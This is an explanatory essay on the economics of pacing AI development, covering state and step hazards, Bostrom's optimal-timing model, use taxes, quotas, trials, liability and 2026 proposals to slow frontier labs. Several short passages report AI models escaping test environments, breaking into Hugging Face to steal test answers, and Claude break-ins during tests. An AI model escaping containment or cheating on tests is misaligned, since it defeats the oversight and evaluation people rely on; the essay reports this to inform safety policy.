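Whether waiting is safe depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard is danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology, such as the chance each year of a war fought with existing nuclear weapons. Step hazard comes from each advance to a higher level, such as switching on a new AI system whose aims nobody can check. The distinction comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes the creation of AI much more capable than people as a step, and adds that delaying this step leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer.

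Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that slower progress can raise the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose society must pass through a stage with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year to reach a safe one. The total risk is about 18 percent if this takes 20 years and about 10 percent if it takes 10. If society stops halfway and stays there, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

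To include step hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard at each moment depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level, so cumulative risk X (the hazard added up over all years) is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). The chance of survival is e^(−X). The table starts from X = 0.2.

| Kind of hazard | Total risk at half speed | At present speed | At double speed |
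|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard (ζ = 0) | 33% | 18% | 10% |
| Step hazard, same danger at any speed (ζ = 1) | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Step hazard, worse when rushed (ζ = 2) | 10% | 18% | 33% |

The real world presumably contains a mixture of state and step hazards. If 0.16 of the cumulative risk were state hazard and 0.04 were the rushed kind of step hazard, the safest speed would be twice the present speed. If the two amounts were swapped, it would be half the present speed. The latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest speed is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), stopping for good does have one advantage, since society never takes the later, more dangerous steps.

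The argument for speed also holds only if the danger eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed, and going slowly at least postpones it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are hopeful that the danger will fall, because richer societies pay more for safety, just as v rises with consumption in Jones's model. Under good policy, the danger would then rise at first and fall later. This fall would not happen if a government ignored the danger as its country grew richer.

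Precautions must keep up with the technology as well. Suppose the hazard at time t is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2). The first factor is the effect of technology, which advances faster when k is higher, and the second is the effect of safety measures, which improve only with the passage of time. The cumulative hazard is then 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. Humanity's chance of surviving is 14 percent when k is 0.5, less than 1 percent when k is 0.8, and zero when k is 1 or more. If safety research and new laws take a fixed number of years, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument for scaling up slowly suggests, faster progress leaves less time for them.

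In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early reader objected that the hazard should drop close to zero if growth halted for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Existing weapons would remain, however, so the objection holds only if all hazard comes from developing new technology. The result is in any case a poor guide to slowing AI alone, since it concerns progress in every technology at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that favouring vaccines over the tools for engineering viruses may reduce risk more than changing the overall speed of progress.

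### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

For people now alive, ordinary death works like a state hazard, a risk that accumulates over time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be best for these people. He counts only their interests and leaves future generations for later work. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

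The simplest version is a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below 97 percent is acceptable. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Allowing for this with a typical value from health research lowers the cut-off only to about 93 percent. The assumed length of life has a much larger effect. If a successful launch extended life to 60 years, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

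Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can lower the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent. Launching now gives each person 1,120 years on average. A year's wait brings a 2.5 percent chance of dying first, which costs 28 of those years, and gives one year of ordinary life in return. To make up the remaining 27 years, safety work must lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, or nearly a tenth of its level. Bostrom's general rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to

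(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The best delays that follow from this formula are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
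| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before anyone has built the system, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is often best to have the system ready sooner than planned. In most of his scenarios, the best pause comes after the system is ready but before its full deployment, and lasts from a few months to a few years.

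In practice this means fast frontier development followed by slow adoption. It also means the length of a pause should depend on evidence. When Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures.

The assumption that all the danger comes at launch seems to me the model's most doubtful one for AI. The Claude break-ins described earlier happened during tests. A superintelligent system might do its damage while researchers were still studying it, in which case a pause before deployment would come too late.

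### Objections to Bostrom's model and his replies

Critics objected most to the omission of future generations. Extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might come later, and many people now alive care about that. Bostrom answered that he doesn't claim his restriction is the correct moral view, only that it may be part of a better one. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people. That may be true, but a government can put most weight on its citizens and still refuse a large risk of human extinction.

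Another objection is that a surgeon asks for the patient's consent, whereas a launch would impose the risk on everyone. People's interests also differ. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait 4 years. Bostrom discusses these conflicts and argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include many sick and old people, favours an earlier date. He agrees that his calculation leaves out some wishes, such as wanting one's children to live, but notes that some people also want their parents to live longer. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This leaves open who would be entitled to accept the risk for people who refuse it.

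Critics also doubted the 1,400-year figure. Medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and a few powerful people might keep the benefits for themselves. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify waiting longer, but thinks it has been slow so far. His simple test can also accept very unequal outcomes. He allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people who die, so a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass, because the average would be 56 years.

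### Which assumptions change the best delay?

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time, starting from a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The first six rows use Bostrom's formulas, and the last three add future people to them.

| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 months |
| Risk falls by 5% a year | None |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | 2.6 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years |
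| Discount rate of 3%, and life after launch is twice as good | None |
| Successful launch extends life to 60 years, not 1,400 | 11 years |
| Future people together count as much as those now alive | 7 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts; other extinction hazards are 0.1% a year | 29 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts; other extinction hazards are 3% a year | None |

Discounting lengthens the optimal delay when the main benefit of launching is extra centuries of life, because those years are far away. If life would also become much better soon after the launch, discounting shortens the delay.

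In the row where future people count as much as those now alive, they are worth another 1,400 years for each living person. Only a failed launch destroys that value, not waiting, so the best delay grows from months to years. The last two rows leave out deaths that don't threaten humanity as a whole. Society should then wait until another year of safety work removes no more risk than the year adds from war, engineered diseases and other state hazards. If those hazards add 0.1 percent a year, that takes decades, while at 3 percent waiting is already more dangerous than launching. If the danger of the launch is a pure step hazard that research cannot reduce, a temporary delay gains nothing, and the only choice is whether to launch at all.

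## Which taxes, limits or trials would keep adoption on the chosen path?

A government can keep firms on its chosen adoption path by setting a price, such as a yearly charge for using AI, or a quantity, such as a cap on the number of licences. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that the choice makes no difference if the government knows every cost and benefit, because each cap then has a matching tax that leads to the same number of users. The choice matters when the government is unsure how much the technology is worth to firms, because it then can't be sure how many firms will use the technology under a tax, or how much firms will lose under a cap.

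### When to fix a price and when a quantity

Suppose the first firm to use an AI tool gains either $80,000 or $120,000 a year, with equal probability, and each additional firm gains $1,000 less than the one before. The regulator must choose a policy before knowing which gain is correct. The table compares a tax with a cap for two kinds of harm. All the figures are invented.

| Harm to others | Policy | Users if the tool is worth less | Users if it is worth more | Average yearly loss compared with a perfect policy |
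|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 from every user | Tax of $50,000 | 30 | 70 | None |
| $50,000 from every user | Cap of 50 firms | 50 | 50 | $200,000 |
| None from the first 50 users, $200,000 from each one after that | Tax of $70,000 (the best rate) | 10 | 50 | $1 million |
| None from the first 50 users, $200,000 from each one after that | Cap of 50 firms | 50 | 50 | None |

If every user does the same harm, a tax equal to that harm leads to the right number of users whatever the tool is worth. A cap lets in 20 firms too many if the tool's value is low, or keeps out 20 that should have adopted if its value is high. If harm begins only after the fiftieth user, perhaps because criminals then find the tool worth attacking, 50 is the right number of users at either value. A tax high enough to stop the fifty-first firm when the value is high would keep out 40 harmless users when it is low.

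The general rule in Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004), an article also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, implies that a cap on a harmful technology is better than a tax when the harm from one more user rises faster than the value to one more user falls, and that a tax is better otherwise. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when pollution crosses borders, each government can use the same comparison of slopes separately, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

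Irreversibility only slightly changes the rule for choosing between a tax and a quota. Baldursson and von der Fehr consider firms that can cut pollution only by buying equipment they cannot resell. Under a quota, the price of permits fluctuates, so these firms put off investing. A constant tax removes that uncertainty. At an interest rate of 4 percent, this makes the tax better until the harm curve is about 2 percent steeper than the cost curve, rather than only until the two are equally steep. However, the irreversible step in their model is cleaning up, not adopting a dangerous technology.

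Weitzman's example of when to set a quantity rather than a price is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them is inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might bring too few planes. An AI system that could escape human control resembles the rescue, because a small mistake in the quantity could be disastrous. The damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is closer to the case that suits a tax, because each sector that adopts AI does the same damage regardless of how many others have.

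The choice of instrument also depends on what regulators can measure. Weitzman points out that it is hard to record how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, an inspector can more easily check whether a clinic has a licence for diagnostic software than tell how heavily the clinic relies on it.

### A tax on using AI

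In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a yearly use tax can make up the difference between the social damage δ and the private damage γ that a firm bears. Before any disaster, the right tax on a sector is

τ = μλη × (δ − γ)/(ρ − g_N) × Q_N

As before, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector gets stuck with the new technology. The rest of the formula is the present value of the damage the sector would then cause but not pay for.

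With the published example's parameters, μλη starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.005. Suppose the damage a sector doesn't pay for would equal its yearly output with the new technology. If the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the tax is 0.005/0.014, or about 36 percent of that output. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the tax is 0.005/0.002, or 250 percent. Misjudging growth by 1.2 percentage points would make the tax too high or too low by a factor of seven.

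At the start, no firm in the example would adopt the new technology even without a tax, so these high rates change nothing. The tax then falls by 4 to 5 percent a year as a share of output, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. With growth of 2.6 percent and no tax, a firm that would do damage of four times its output and bear half of it would adopt after 29 years. The tax that year is 20 percent of the firm's output, which is enough to make it wait. By year 40 the tax has fallen to 12 percent and the firm adopts, just when the planner would want it to.

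The tax in dollars eventually falls to zero only if λ is larger than the technology's growth rate. If the average wait for a disaster were 40 years instead of 20, λ would be 0.025. That is slightly below a growth rate of 2.6 percent, so the tax bill would rise forever, although more slowly than output.

To set such a tax, a regulator must estimate the social and private damage for every sector, as well as the chance and timing of a disaster. Setting the temporary robot taxes described earlier requires different information, because they are meant to support displaced workers.

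A single tax rate for the whole economy is simpler, but at any rate, the firms that bear the least damage themselves still adopt first. In the earlier example, social media companies bear less damage than trucking companies, but the planner wanted them to wait until year 43 and trucking companies only until year 24. A constant tax of 19 percent of output would delay adoption until year 43 in social media and year 45 in trucking. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can produce the best path only if the sectors that do the most damage also bear the most.

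### Keeping dangerous sectors out until a date

Acemoglu and Lensman's regulatory sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Sectors with social damage below a threshold may adopt at any time, and all others must wait until a set date. Banning AI in social media until year 43, with no restriction on trucking, would make both sectors adopt on the planner's dates. If every sector causes more damage than it bears itself, some sandbox is always better than no regulation. Adding a uniform tax improves the result further, because firms in the permitted sectors would otherwise adopt too early.

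The regulator mainly needs to know which sectors could do the most damage, and doesn't need to know how much of that damage each firm would bear. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this approach to the European Union's AI Act, which applies stricter rules to uses it classes as high-risk.

One drawback is that all the restricted sectors may switch on the same day. In the illustration where private damage is the square root of social damage, suppose a government kept the more dangerous half of the economy out until year 40. With growth of 2.6 percent, every firm in that half would have wanted to adopt by year 31, so they would all switch when the restriction ended. The planner would have spread these switches over years 35 to 43. A sudden switch could also overwhelm retraining programmes. Lifting the restriction in stages, with the most dangerous sectors last, would reduce the problem.

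### Trials before release

A tax on harm also works badly if companies and regulators disagree about how likely the harm is. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an AI developer is more optimistic than society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic. Suppose the developer earns 10 from each user. Society expects each user to cause 15 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only 4. If the developer must pay for the harm that actually occurs, it expects to make 6 per user, so it releases the product even though society expects to lose 5 per user. The tax would work perfectly if both sides expected the same harm.

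The regulator could instead charge $15 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. That would stop an immediate full release, but the developer might still run too large a trial. Suppose the population is 100 million and a trial with 10 million users is certain to produce useful information. For smaller trials, the probability of useful information follows the square-root rule described earlier. The regulator expects a loss of $10 per trial user and values the information at $1 per person in the population.

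| Users in the trial | Chance of information | Expected value of information | Expected loss during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 50% | $50 million | $25 million |
| 10 million | 100% | $100 million | $100 million |

The best trial has 2.5 million users. A developer that expects the results to be twice as valuable as the regulator does would choose 10 million, even if a tax made it bear the whole expected loss. The regulator estimates that the larger trial would have no net benefit.

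A tax could correct this if it charged optimistic developers more, but they would then pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a single per-user tax rate, set for the average developer, generally leaves some trials too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose two stages of regulation instead. The regulator first decides whether the expected benefits of a release exceed the expected harms. If they do, the developer may release the product to everyone. If not, the developer may test it on a limited number of users, which they call a sandbox. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. In the example, the limit would be 2.5 million users. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and therefore tests on as many users as the limit allows, so the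 regulator doesn't need to know what any developer believes. If a release cannot be reversed, a trial has no value in this model, and the regulator either permits or forbids the product.

The case against taxes applies only to simple ones. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that confiscated a developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the best trial size would work as well as the two-stage rule. But such a tax is a limit enforced with a fine, and the regulator would need the same information to set it as to set a limit.

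The result also assumes the regulator's beliefs are correct. If the regulator overestimates the harm, two-stage approval will keep useful products off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making developers pay for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree. They also warn that large companies may sway the rules in their favour and that compliance costs could discourage innovation.

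In the 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues instead found that regulatory approval was not enough. Compulsory testing combined with liability for harm, with no approval needed before release, came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. The two models cover different problems. In the 2023 model, developers and society held the same beliefs about risk, but developers also chose how novel to make their algorithms, and approval at the end did not stop them from designing ones that were too risky. The 2026 model adds disagreement about risk but starts with an algorithm that already exists. Two-stage approval may therefore be a good way to control releases, but may not stop companies from building overly risky systems.

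### Quotas and adaptive speed limits

A regulator may not know what a company can find out about its technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that does best in the worst case over what the company might privately learn. The company decides how far to develop an irreversible technology, and it is keener to continue than the regulator because, for example, it bears only part of the harm. Under the best rule, the company pays a fixed fee to take part, pays no further tax as development continues, and may not exceed a quota.

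There is no tax below the quota because a company that stops early probably has good grounds. Suppose the next step in development would bring a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 40 if it is dangerous, and the company receives all of the gain but bears only half of the loss. Society should continue if the chance of danger is below 20 percent, while the company continues if it is below 33 percent. If the company stops because it puts the chance at 40 percent, the regulator would want it to stop too. A tax on each step would influence when the company stops, even though the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned.

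The quota is for cases where the company believes the chance is between 20 and 33 percent. In that range, the company keeps developing even though society would be better off if it stopped. Each step without a disaster may make the company slightly more confident, but never enough that society would also want to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a tax proportional to the level of development can fail badly here, with no limit on the loss. A quota stops development however optimistic the company is. If the regulator also learns, it should raise or lower the quota as its own beliefs change.

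In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model, the regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and revises the cap as it learns from use and from waiting. The best caps are the levels the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. For example, a health ministry might let 10 percent of hospitals use diagnostic software in the first year and 20 percent in the second if no serious faults appeared. A company that privately discovers a fault could stop at 12 percent. Because the company is more eager to expand than the ministry, any news bad enough to make the company hold back would also make the ministry want to hold back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that with these caps the regulator does at least as well on average as it would by controlling the technology directly with its own information, and that no other rule can guarantee a better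 result.

They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would keep to. Other rules can give the same guarantee by adding charges and payments below the cap. At some point, however, the regulator could replace them with a rule that is never worse and sometimes better, so a company would have reason to doubt that they will last. A speed limit without such charges doesn't have this problem. (The 2024 rule includes a fee because that model counts the regulator's revenue as a benefit, which the 2026 model does not.)

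"Worst case" in these theorems covers anything the company might privately learn and, in the 2026 model, many possible preferences, as long as they make the company more willing to gamble than society. It doesn't cover mistakes by the regulator, who must know how good or bad the technology would be at each scale, share the company's initial beliefs and interpret new evidence correctly. An overconfident regulator would set the caps too high, so the theorems don't resolve the disagreement about risk that Guerreiro and colleagues study.

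Protecting against the worst case can also hold back safe software. If the company in the example discovers that its software is safe but cannot convince the ministry, the cap still holds it at 20 percent. A regulator with a fair idea of what companies know might do better on average with a different rule.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. Their model has only one company. If there were many, the regulator would have to divide up the permitted amount, perhaps by auctioning licences, and prevent small users from evading the limit. For frontier developers, the equivalent would be a limit on the computing power they use in training, and the regulator would also have to consider rivals abroad.

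### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under liability, a government makes companies pay for harm after it happens instead of setting a limit in advance. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that this is often better than banning a technology or research on it. In his model, two versions of a technology compete, and society can learn whether a version is harmful only by using it. Liability gives firms a reason to consider possible harm before it happens, but still lets them use a technology that is worth the risk.

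Gans also points out that more research can make a harmful technology worth keeping. Suppose each advance adds 10 to a technology's yearly output, and its harm turns out to be 15 a year. Society should abandon it after one advance but keep it after two, when it produces 20. A ban on research would prevent the second advance. But Gans assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the danger, so his model leaves out developers who expect to pay little because they underestimate it.

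Liability also has little effect on a company that cannot pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a start-up with assets of $5 million uses an AI system that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the start-up can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected cost is only $50,000 a year. If AI raises its profits by $2 million a year, it will use the system even though the expected net loss to society is $8 million a year.

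Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year, and the start-up would no longer want to use the system. The insurer also bases the premium on its own estimate of the risk, so an optimistic company cannot ignore that risk. But the required cover must be large enough. If the law required only $100 million of cover, the premium could be about $1 million and the start-up would still go ahead.

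Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. Guerreiro and colleagues mention recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from corporate policies. If no insurer will cover a use of AI, compulsory insurance effectively bans it, even if its benefits exceed its risks. No insurer has enough money to pay for the largest disasters, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

Both liability and insurance depend on victims being able to prove who harmed them. If courts can trace only one in ten cases of fraud committed with a model back to that model, its developer expects to pay for a tenth of the harm. Courts could multiply the damages by ten to compensate, but small companies would then be even less able to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues see limited liability and untraceable harm as reasons to act before release. In a version of their model where a developer can never pay more than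 its revenue, a tax on actual harm no longer gives the best result, but two-stage approval still does.

### Comparing the instruments

Governments can combine these instruments, for example by requiring insurance for ordinary uses and trials for dangerous ones.

| Instrument | What the regulator must know | Main strength | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use tax for each sector | Social and private damage in every sector, and the chance and timing of a disaster | Can put every sector on the planner's path | Small errors about growth can make the rate far too high or low |
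| Uniform use tax | The damage that the next sector to adopt would do without paying for it | One rate is simple to run | Dangerous sectors may still adopt first |
| Waiting dates for dangerous sectors | Which sectors could do the most damage, and roughly when they become safe enough | Can correct the order of adoption | Many sectors may switch on the same day |
| Limited trial, then approval or withdrawal | Expected benefits and harms, and how much a trial of each size would reveal | Works even if developers hide their beliefs | A pessimistic regulator blocks useful products, and slow harms may not show up in the trial |
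| Fixed quota with no tax below it | The level at which development should stop on present knowledge | Limits the loss from an overconfident company | Holds back a technology that proves safe, unless the regulator revises it |
| Adaptive speed limit | Benefits and harms at each scale, and how to interpret new evidence | Best worst-case guarantee, and one that the regulator has reason to keep | The regulator's own mistakes, or evasion by firms |
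| Liability | Who caused the harm and how large it was | Leaves decisions to the firms that know the technology best | Firms are too small to pay, too optimistic or impossible to trace |
| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require | Makes small firms face the cost of large risks | Insurers refuse cover, or the required amount is too low |

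## Can frontier AI development be slowed while rivals continue?

A country can slow frontier AI development on its own for roughly as long as its closest rival needs to catch up. For the United States, that may be about a year. Whether a year's delay would make AI much safer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. A single company probably has less time, because its competitors at home may be close behind.

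### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

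The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, soon responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives four ways to slow American companies. The table is based on that paper.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies can prepare training data in advance and use it when the pause ends |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
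| Only older models for AI research | Models may help with AI research nine months after their training ends | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
| Monthly risk cap | Each company may cause at most a 1 percent existential risk per month | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

The group would start with the pause, which is the easiest to enforce, then choose one of the next two options, and eventually adopt the risk cap. It wants companies to publish their safety research so that they have little reason to disguise other work as safety work, since they would pay for all the computing power and share the results with their competitors. But companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the research less useful.

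The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if assessors are competent, because a company could meet it by switching to a safer design instead of slowing down. The example cap is very lenient by the standards of other industries. The American aviation regulator, for example, allows a chance of catastrophic failure of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

Earlier in 2026, Amodei called for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he also wanted slower development, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models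 are far more informative, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* adds that time would still matter if AI did most of the safety research.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. A follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

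### Who supports a slowdown, and who objects

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of some of the largest rival AI companies joined Amodei's call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX among them. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his proposal. Companies that are ahead could also design a slowdown that protects them from newcomers.

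Other critics think the companies' proposals are too weak. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and says that its race to build superintelligence pushes other companies to race too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

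The main objection to slowing down at all is that China would gain an advantage. People also disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz links many disagreements about pacing to how fast people expect AI to improve. Even members of the AI Futures Project disagreed in August about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately. Some thought doing so was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good.

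### Bills in Congress and California

No federal law yet limits the pace of frontier development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) counted three serious proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status | What distinguishes it |
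|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised bill | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Bill | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November (the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The act would limit the growth of capabilities and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI also takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering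 to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. If that progress began when the act passed, it could be complete before the limits applied.

Requiring approval for releases is a weaker way to slow development, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. SB 27, a California bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December, addresses this. Starting on 1 April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. These limits would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

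### Can a government limit both risk and delay?

A government that slows its own companies would like to promise that the danger will never exceed some monthly limit, and also that no advance will come so late that a rival gets there first. The economist Li Gan examines when a government can keep both promises. In the model in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The danger at any moment is

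hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Gan's example uses the AI Futures Project's figures. At full speed, the 18-month period described above carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no advance may come more than 12 months late, which extends the period to at most 30 months. The hazard may not exceed 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent a month for each.

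With no safety knowledge, simply running the final model would carry a catastrophe hazard of 2.82 a month, or an average wait of about eleven days. Safety research has to reduce that hazard by a factor of 57. Gan's figures imply companies could halve it every 2.9 months if they put all their computing power into safety research.

Halvings needed: log₂(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 5.8

Time needed: 5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17.2 months (before rounding)

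Lowest workable productivity: 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the research would take 34 months, so no policy could keep both promises. The actual requirement is higher, because a company that spent all 30 months on safety research would have no time left to build the final model.

### Learning first and developing later

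Gan proposes a "learn-then-replay" policy. For the first 12 months, a company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path exactly a year late.

The company can do plenty of safety research in the second stage because its computing power quadruples during the year of waiting. Research that would have used half of its computing power now needs only an eighth, and the other seven-eighths can go to safety. At the assumed productivity, the company halves the hazard 4.1 times in the first year and another 5.8 times during the next 18 months, or 9.9 times in all. It needs only 6.8 halvings, which is one more than before because moving to a stronger model at full speed adds as much danger as running it. The policy therefore works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level (6.8/9.9). Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether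 any policy would work.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed example. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They bear that loss early because they get no service for the first 30 months. A company probably couldn't survive this without government money.

If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a milder version would be enough to again hold the risk to 8 percent. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety research alone and then give 21 percent of its computing power to development, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would still lose about half of the value over the first two years, but only 4.1 percent over five years.

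### How far to trust the example

All the main inputs are judgements. The AI Futures Project chose the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the year of delay as an illustration. It also guessed that a good risk cap would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from that guess by assuming the cap is equivalent to a 12-month pause. Surveys of AI researchers have given much lower median risks, of 5 to 10 percent.

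The table applies Gan's formulas to other assumptions while keeping the same monthly limit.

| Assumption changed | Lowest productivity at which any policy could work | Productivity needed for learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed risk is 25 percent | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Full-speed risk is 10 percent | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Rival needs only 6 months to catch up | 0.72 | 0.91 |
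| Half of early safety knowledge no longer applies to the final model | 0.57 | About 1.3 |

The last row is the most worrying, because learning first is useful only if lessons from today's models still apply to much stronger ones. If they often don't, researchers may learn more from a pause closer to the arrival of dangerous models, which is also why Bostrom favoured a late pause. In Gan's model, however, a late pause cannot make up for exceeding the monthly limit before the pause starts.

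A monthly limit can also allow a high total risk, which would reach 77 percent if companies stayed exactly at the limit for all 30 months. The total risk under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays far below the limit until near the end.

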